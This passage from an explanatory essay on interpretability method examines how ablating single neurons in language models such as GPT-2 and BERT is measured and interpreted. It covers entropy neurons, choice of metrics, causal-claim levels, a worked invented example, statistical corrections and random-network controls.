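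The label researchers give a neuron can depend heavily on what they were searching for, as neuron 2,910 in this layer shows. Balogh found it on most of his lists of high-scoring neurons for facts, and he also places it among the five that push the output towards common words. Niu and colleagues found it when they looked for neurons that make GPT-2 predict masculine pronouns. Stolfo and colleagues identified it as a neuron that regulates confidence. It may have several of these roles, but a neuron with a broad influence on the output will turn up in searches for many different things.

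### Neurons that set confidence

Stolfo and colleagues explain how the confidence neurons described earlier, which they call entropy neurons, can lengthen the residual stream without favoring any particular token. The stream in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and changes along about 12 directions have almost no direct effect on any token's score. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions, so they should affect the scores mainly through the final normalization.

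To test this, they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, once letting the normalization scale adjust and once keeping it frozen. For 100 random neurons, freezing the scale did not significantly change the effect of the ablation. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence. They retrained GPT-2 Medium to work without normalization, after which ablating its three strongest confidence neurons no longer affected its predictions. Ordinary retraining weakened these neurons' effect but did not eliminate it. Beyond GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in LLaMA2-7B, and *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that ablating 30 such neurons made models more confident when answering questions about a text,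 while ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect.

These neurons seem to protect the model against confident errors. One of them, neuron 2,378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large errors. It is most active when text repeats and the model predicts that the repetition will continue. When the researchers gave the model repeated text and held the neuron to its usual level, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

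Shrinking the scores changes probabilities but not the order of the tokens. If normalization multiplies every score by $c$, then for any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\ln\frac{p'_a}{p'_b} = c\,\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

where $p$ is a token's probability before the ablation and $p'$ is its probability afterwards. (This ignores a small constant that some models add after rescaling.) As long as $c$ is positive, the more likely token stays more likely. A value below 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a value above 1 spreads them out.

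Removing an entropy neuron usually makes the model more confident, which should raise the probability of "Dublin" if it is already the top answer. But there are at least two ways in which removal could lower that probability. If the neuron is less active than usual on the Dublin prompt, replacing its activation with the mean makes the model less confident. And if "Dublin" is only the second choice, extra confidence can make it less likely. For example, if "Dublin" has a score of 2 and its only rival, "Cork", has a score of 3, "Dublin" has a probability of 27%. Doubling both scores cuts this to 12%. The second case is a risk in studies such as Yu and Ananiadou's, which used prompts where the answer only had to be in the top ten.

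Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which shift the model's predictions towards or away from how common each token is in general. Unlike entropy neurons, these can change how the tokens rank by probability. Removing one could make "Dublin" less likely and "the" more likely on prompts of every kind.

### Losing the answer to the prompt

A model can also fail to give a fact because it copies a different answer from the prompt. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons help prevent this. They gave models a false statement and asked them to complete the same sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether each model gave the answer it had learned in training, copied the false one, or gave some other answer. They then replaced the entropy neurons' activations with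 their means and recorded the answers again.

The prompt falsely stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. With the neurons ablated, the model Phi-1.5 completed "Kentucky's official language is" with "Japanese" instead of "English". Someone who saw only that "English" had disappeared could conclude that the neurons stored Kentucky's official language.

Such cases were rare, though. These are the results for 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, with the average for 100 random sets of 12 neurons:

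| Change in the answer | Entropy neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| From learned to copied | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| From some other answer to copied | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| No change from learned | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Most of the shift towards copying came from answers that were neither learned nor copied before ablation. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in whether an answer is learned or copied. Across all answers, ablating these neurons changed the source more often than ablating nearly every random set in three models, and more often than about 91% or 92% of random sets in two others. But the effect on learned facts in Phi-1.5 is too small to explain a large drop in a typical ablation study. The more useful part of the work is its method, which records where the new answer came from.

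### Choosing what to measure

We can't tell these jobs apart by the probability of the right answer. In the invented example below, only four words have a realistic chance of completing the Dublin prompt, and the table gives their scores. Each ablation lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 81% to 55%, but "Dublin" remains the top answer.

| Effect of the ablation | "Dublin" | "Cork" | "London" | "the" | Dublin's lead over Cork |
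|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The model becomes less confident | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| "Dublin" loses support | 4.76 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.76 |
| All Irish cities lose support | 4.08 | 2.08 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The model copies "London" from earlier in the prompt | 6 | 4 | 5.54 | 3 | 2 |

The lead, which researchers call the logit difference, is a common alternative to probability. If the logits of all Irish cities fall equally, Dublin's lead over Cork doesn't change, and a researcher who measured only that lead would report no effect, even though Dublin's lead over London falls from 3 to about 1. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring the lead over several rivals, including another Irish city, a foreign capital and a common word.

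Comparing several leads can also reveal a change in confidence. When the model becomes less confident, every lead shrinks by the same proportion, including Cork's lead over London, whereas that lead stays at 1 when only "Dublin" loses support.

Reporting the scores themselves as well as the leads between them helps show whether a lead fell because the right answer's score dropped or because a rival's rose. The scores need a common reference point, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting the average score over the whole vocabulary from each score provides one.

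In a second study, Yavuz shows why this is useful. The three models answered questions that combined two facts, such as one about The Lion King whose answer was "Scar". Answering it requires first identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from a simpler question, in this example "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across the questions, this lowered the right answer's score by a median of 3.7 and raised the intermediate answer's score by 4.1. Zeroing a different set of 12 neurons, chosen for the effect of zeroing, lowered the right answer's score more, by 5.4, but raised the intermediate answer's score less, by 2.7.

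Rank and the top answer show whether the loss would matter to someone using the model, and changes in confidence barely affect them. But they change only when one word overtakes another, so removing a neuron that supplies half of Dublin's lead could leave Dublin's rank unchanged. This is one reason the 5.2% of changed choices in BERT is hard to interpret. Rank is more informative when the answer falls a long way, since dropping below 30,000 other tokens suggests something very different from dropping to second place.

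If the top answer does change, the new one is a clue to the neuron's job:

| What replaces "Dublin" | What the neuron may have done |
|---|---|
| "Cork" | Helped to tell the capital from other Irish cities |
| "Paris" | Helped to identify the country |
| "Ireland" | Helped the model move from the country to its capital |
| "the" | Held back common words |
| A city mentioned earlier in the prompt | Held back copying |
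| The same nonsense on every question | Kept the model working at all |

These are only suggestions, because the replacement also depends on which other answers the model already gave a high probability. If "Cork" was a close second, almost any disturbance could make it the top answer. To count as evidence about the neuron, the same new answer should appear less often under size-matched nulls than under the real ablation.

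In Yavuz's experiments, copying in activations from the simpler question made the models start their answer with the intermediate one in 26 of 32 cases, and random neurons never made the intermediate answer overtake the right one. This suggests that the neurons carried the intermediate answer, but part of the effect was general disruption. When Yavuz copied in activations from an unrelated question, the right answer still lost a median of 85% to 92% of its lead, depending on the model. These models also tend to give the intermediate answer when they make mistakes, so they may have answered "Simba" partly because the disruption weakened "Scar".

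## Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers write that a neuron "encodes" a fact, "mediates" an answer or "stores" knowledge, often based on similar experiments. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. A common example was the use of "encodes" to describe an activation-patching result. The count depends on how strongly one reads such verbs, and they attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

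Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first is association, where the activation and the answer vary together. The second is intervention, where changing the activation changes the answer, on average over a set of prompts. The third is counterfactual and concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for ablation, because a model's calculation involves no chance until it picks a word, so a researcher can rerun the prompt without the neuron and see whether the answer changes. As they also point out, it is hard to decide what to hold fixed during the rerun, since a backup component may compensate for the missing neuron.

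Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state the conditions under which their results would support a causal claim. A causal claim based on ablating a single neuron depends on at least three conditions. The relevant information must be concentrated in that neuron or a few others, the ablation must remove all of it, and the change in output must reflect the concept under study.

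Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in any of ten papers they examined, though six discussed some of them. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found none, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't be expected. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Authors would say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and what supports it, then number their assumptions. For each assumption, they would give a test or a finding that would count against it, and explain what changes if it fails. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made a similar demand in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, and used single-neuron methods as one of their two examples of overreliance on intuition.

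### Five claims of increasing strength

The scale below applies this idea to neurons and facts. It combines tests from different authors, none of whom proposed the whole scale. Each claim also needs the evidence for the claims above it.

| Claim about the neuron | Evidence it needs | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It influences the answer | Ablating it lowers the answer's probability on prompts that played no part in choosing it | The drop disappears on new prompts |
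| It influences the answer through what it computes | The drop survives better replacement values and clearly exceeds the harm from size-matched nulls | Only zeroing does harm, or the nulls do about as much |
| It affects this fact specifically | Equally difficult facts about the same subject, and others with the same relation, barely change | Other capitals, or other facts about Ireland, suffer about as much |
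| It carries the fact across wordings | The effect holds for synonyms and new sentence forms, and copying the activation into another country's prompt makes "Dublin" more likely there | The effect depends on one form of words, or the copied activation only disrupts the other answer |
| It stores the fact | It still turns "Ireland" and "capital" into "Dublin" when earlier sources of "Dublin" are gone, and removing it together with its backups abolishes recall | An earlier component had already supplied "Dublin", or later layers work it out from a more general signal |

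Arora and colleagues separated the prompts used to choose neurons from those used to test them. Li and Janson called for better replacement values, and Kousar and Zia contributed the size-matched null. Neuropsychologists developed the comparison with other tasks. Niu and colleagues argued for testing with synonyms and reversed statements, and Balogh argued for separating storage from influence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* and work by Kadu and colleagues show the need to remove neurons together, because removing them one at a time misses some effects.

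### One neuron through every test

Suppose a researcher zeroes each of a small model's 36,864 neurons in turn, using six wordings of the question about Ireland's capital (the numbers in this example are invented). Zeroing one neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 62% to 38%, the largest drop for any neuron. She suspects that this neuron stores the fact. Before testing it further, she writes down the tests she will run and decides to treat a content effect of less than 2 percentage points in either direction as no effect.

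| Test | Result | What she can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the neuron on 60 new prompts | "Dublin" falls by 18 points instead of 24 | The neuron influences the answer |
| Try other replacement values | It falls by 15 points with the mean over other countries' capital questions, and by 12 with a fitted constant | Most of the influence doesn't depend on using zero |
| Run 100 size-matched nulls along other neurons' output vectors | They do 3 points of harm on average and 9 at most, which leaves a content effect of 12 | It influences the answer through what it computes |
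| Test 40 other capitals | Content effect of 0.4 | It doesn't help with capitals in general |
| Test 20 other facts about Ireland | Average content effect of 5, with two facts above 12 | It helps with facts about Ireland |
| Reword the question | Content effect of 10 with synonyms for "capital", and 0.5 when the prompt describes Ireland without naming it | It helps when the prompt names Ireland |
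| Remove it with three suspected backups | "Dublin" falls by 48 points, compared with 6 when only the three backups go | It is one of at least four neurons that share the work |
| Copy its activation into questions about France | "Dublin" rises from 1% to 7% for the capital, and "Irish" from 0.5% to 4% for the language | It tells later layers that the subject is Ireland |

The neuron's activation is 6 on the Ireland prompts. The three replacement values are 0, 1 and 2, so each unit of activation corresponds to about 3 points. She uses the mean from the null test onwards.

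Ablating the neuron hurt the model's performance on two of the 20 other facts about Ireland more than on the capital, so the neuron is not specific to the capital. The later tests still matter, but they now test a different claim, that the neuron helps the model identify the country.

Removing the neuron alone does 15 points of harm and removing its backups alone does 6, but removing them all together does 48, which is 27 more than the sum. If removing random groups of four matched neurons does only 5 points of harm, the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the extra harm. In the swap, adding the neuron's signal to the France prompt has about three times the effect, in log-odds, of removing it from the Ireland prompt, as one would expect if the backups partly compensate for its loss.

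The results on the language question rule out the idea that the neuron stores the capital. Its output vector always points in the same direction, but it makes "Dublin" more likely on one question and "Irish" more likely on the other. Later layers must therefore be turning a general signal about Ireland into whichever fact answers the prompt. She could defend this sentence: "When a prompt names Ireland, this neuron helps the model identify the country, and replacing its activation with its average for other countries lowers the probability of 'Dublin' by about 15 points, 12 more than comparable disturbances do."

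### How certain each number is

A 5% significance test on 36,864 neurons would flag about 1,840 of them even if none had a real effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A neuron would then need an effect of about 4.8 standard errors instead of 2. Holm's procedure, which Kousar and Zia used across the blocks of each model, is slightly less strict. It divides the 5% by the full number of tests for the smallest p-value, by one fewer for the next smallest, and so on until a result fails.

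New prompts mostly solve this problem. The researcher selected only one neuron from the scan, so her first test of it on the 60 new prompts needs no correction for the number of neurons scanned. If she had selected ten, she would have to correct for ten tests. New prompts also remove the luck that helped the neuron rank first in the scan, which is why the drop shrank from 24 points to 18. The later tests need no further correction if the claim has to pass all of them, because requiring another test can't make a false positive more likely.

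Her 60 prompts came from 12 sentence templates, with five prompts from each. Prompts that share a template tend to react alike, so treating them as 60 independent observations would make the result look too precise. The nulls add uncertainty of their own, because another 100 directions would give a slightly different average. An approximate standard error for the content effect is

$$\mathrm{SE}(C) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_T^2}{T} + \frac{s_D^2}{D}}$$

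where $T$ is the number of templates, $D$ is the number of null draws, and $s_T$ and $s_D$ are the standard deviations across templates and across draws. With $s_T = 6.6$ and $s_D = 2.5$, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the 95% interval for the content effect runs from about 8 to 16. With a single draw the standard error would be 3.1. But running 400 draws instead of 100 would barely change it, while using 48 templates instead of 12 would almost halve it.

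Variation between random shuffles matters most for single components. In the first block of Swin-T, the harm from individual shuffles had a standard deviation of 1.32 points, and the content effect that Kousar and Zia measured fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten. For the average over all blocks in MambaVision-T, accounting for this variation widened the interval by only 4%.

A claim of no effect needs an equivalence test like the one Kousar and Zia ran. The test uses a 90% interval instead of the usual 95% because it consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. If the interval for prompts that don't name Ireland runs from −0.9 to 1.9 points, it fits inside the researcher's margin of 2, so she can report no meaningful effect. If reversed statements such as "Dublin is the capital of" gave an interval from −1 to 7, the effect would not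 be significant but could still be large, so she should call the result unresolved.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they could choose one that the data happen to meet. Kousar and Zia based theirs partly on how much the harm varied between shuffles of the same block. They added a second margin, for content relative to total harm, after they had seen the main results, so they told readers to treat that margin as descriptive.

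Kadu and colleagues registered their criteria before collecting new data on the name-copying circuit. The interaction between two attention heads had to stay below 0.10 in score and below 1% of the range of the second head's effect. The interaction met both limits in all eight sentence templates, though the first was easy to meet because it was more than ten times the typical interaction in their earlier data. Their criteria also required a comparison with control heads, which they could not resolve, so they kept the label "exploratory" for the whole result.

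### Checking the results along the way

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. If she checks the results after every 50 prompts and stops once the interval excludes zero, each extra check raises the probability of a false positive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often she checks them.

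The method first requires a precise target, which is the average of some score over a stated set of prompts and a stated set of interventions. The score must lie between 0 and 1. Around the average of the first $n$ results, the simplest version then puts an interval with half-width

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

Each look at the data uses up a small part, $\delta_n$, of the total allowed error, $\delta$. The parts add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many looks, so the chance that the interval ever misses the true average is at most $\delta$. This protection makes the interval wider: with $\delta$ = 5%, the half-width after 1,000 tests is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the same kind of interval if the number of tests is fixed in advance.

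A second version of the interval is much narrower when the results vary little. It tests each possible value of the true average with an imaginary gambler who bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so the interval excludes every value against which the gambler has reached $20. Asiaee applied both versions to 13 attention heads from GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit. Restoring their activations recovered 97% of the right name's lead on average. Showing that the true average was at least 90% took 1,875 tests with the simple version and 102 with the betting version.

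The researcher can also choose later interventions based on earlier results. If copying an activation from the Norway prompt keeps giving odd results, she may want to raise its share of the tests from the planned 2% to 10%. She then gives each of those results a fifth of its usual weight, so that the average still reflects the original plan. This weighting kept Asiaee's evaluations valid, but choosing tests this way didn't make them faster. On a simplified image classifier, concentrating on past failures took a median of 3,800 tests to certify a score of 90%, compared with 1,217 for ordinary sampling. It also took slightly longer to show that a poor score was poor.

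These guarantees apply to one score and one planned set of interventions. They don't hold if a researcher switches scores halfway through, and scanning many neurons still requires a correction. The choice of interventions also matters. One simplified classifier agreed with the original 98% of the time when Asiaee swapped about a tenth of its internal values, but only 56% when he swapped half. The recovery score for attention heads counts any harmful patch as zero, which can inflate the average.

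Asiaee states that the method makes estimates reliable but does not show what they mean. If removing a confidence neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 10 points, a valid interval around 10 does not help determine whether the neuron stores the fact.

### The same analysis on a network that knows nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for AI, in which researchers run their whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for and see whether they still find it.

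In one example, a BERT model with random weights was given 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict the sentiment with some success. The correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. Other results can be far above chance but no better than those from a random network, and only a direct comparison with one would reveal this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem with automatic scoring.

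A relative drop in probability should be reported with the starting probability, because a model that doesn't know a fact could still show a large drop. An untrained GPT-2 gives "Dublin" a probability of about 0.002%, roughly one in 50,257. It has no fact for ablation to remove, which makes it an awkward control, but a search for influential neurons would still return some. If zeroing them lowered the probability from 0.0020% to 0.0014%, the relative drop would be 30%, about the same as Dai and colleagues reported for knowledge neurons in BERT. This would not show that their neurons are spurious, since BERT does know the facts.

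Closer controls keep most of the model intact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting the weights of one block, using a partly trained version of the model, or shuffling the labels. For facts, shuffling could mean searching for the neurons behind a false answer, such as Oslo as the capital of Ireland, and running the same tests on them. If those neurons pass as often as the Dublin neurons do, the procedure itself is producing the successes. Twenty random controls are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ controls is $1/(B+1)$. Beating them is still a low bar, as the same paper acknowledges, because it shows only that the result depends on something the network learned.

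### When several explanations fit

Even a real mechanism can have more than one description that passes every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent ways of assigning logical operations, such as AND and OR, to its neurons.

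They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps. For 159 such matches, some for each algorithm, swapping activations between inputs gave exactly the results the algorithm predicted.

Many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a redundant connection, so the raw count probably exaggerates the disagreement. It is also unclear how the problem changes with scale. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, but a language model learns far more than four tasks. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively to find out which effect is stronger.

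Finding one group of neurons that can produce "Dublin" doesn't show that no other group can. An author making a claim about storage can therefore call the group "a" source of the answer, but would need to search for others before calling it "the" source. Favoring the simplest candidate doesn't remove the ambiguity, since Méloux and colleagues found that preferring smaller circuits failed to single out one explanation.

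A more useful step is to look for an experiment whose result would differ between the remaining explanations. In the worked case, most of the results fit both a neuron that stores several Irish facts and one that identifies Ireland for later layers to use. The swap into the language question helped distinguish the two, because a neuron that directly promoted "Dublin" and "Irish" would have promoted both on both questions.

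### When less evidence is enough

The tests on the invented neuron need fewer than 20,000 runs of a short prompt, which take minutes with a small model on one graphics processor. Kousar and Zia ran seven versions of 50,000 images through MambaVision-T in 14 minutes. Testing all 36,864 neurons this way would take some 700 million runs, so the full set makes sense only for neurons that someone wants to make a strong claim about. Writing good prompts and finding equally difficult facts takes longer than running the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands, which seems right as long as authors describe the neurons as candidates.

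An engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting neurons doesn't need to know what those neurons do. Zeroing them and measuring performance on representative text shows how much the deletion hurts the model, whether the cause is lost knowledge or fragility. The cause matters only if the engineer plans to retrain the model afterwards, since retraining might restore a constant that a neuron supplied more easily than a missing fact.

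Editing a fact is a harder case. Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact barely helps to predict where an edit will work, so an editor can reasonably ignore where the fact is stored and test the edited model on other wordings and other facts. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless list knowledge editing among the tasks that need the most precise account of a model's internal variables, and note that edits can revert on paraphrases. Both positions can be right, because testing an edit shows only whether it worked on the prompts tested, and an account of the mechanism would help to predict where it will fail.

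Joshi and colleagues also discuss a more general form of the practical view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025). On this view, interpretability should be judged by success on well-chosen tasks rather than by whether researchers have found the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if it would carry over to the real goal, and that a method can succeed for reasons that don't carry over. Researchers who ablate a neuron therefore need to test held-out wordings and unrelated facts, even when nobody cares whether the neuron "stores" anything.

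A more basic objection is that "stores" has no clear meaning in a distributed system, where each fact depends on many weights and each weight affects many facts. This is usually a good reason to avoid the word for single neurons, but the claim can still be tested. If a fact is spread over 1,000 neurons, the claim that one of them stores it is false, and researchers can apply the same tests to larger groups. If only the whole model passes, saying that it stores the fact adds nothing to saying that it knows it.
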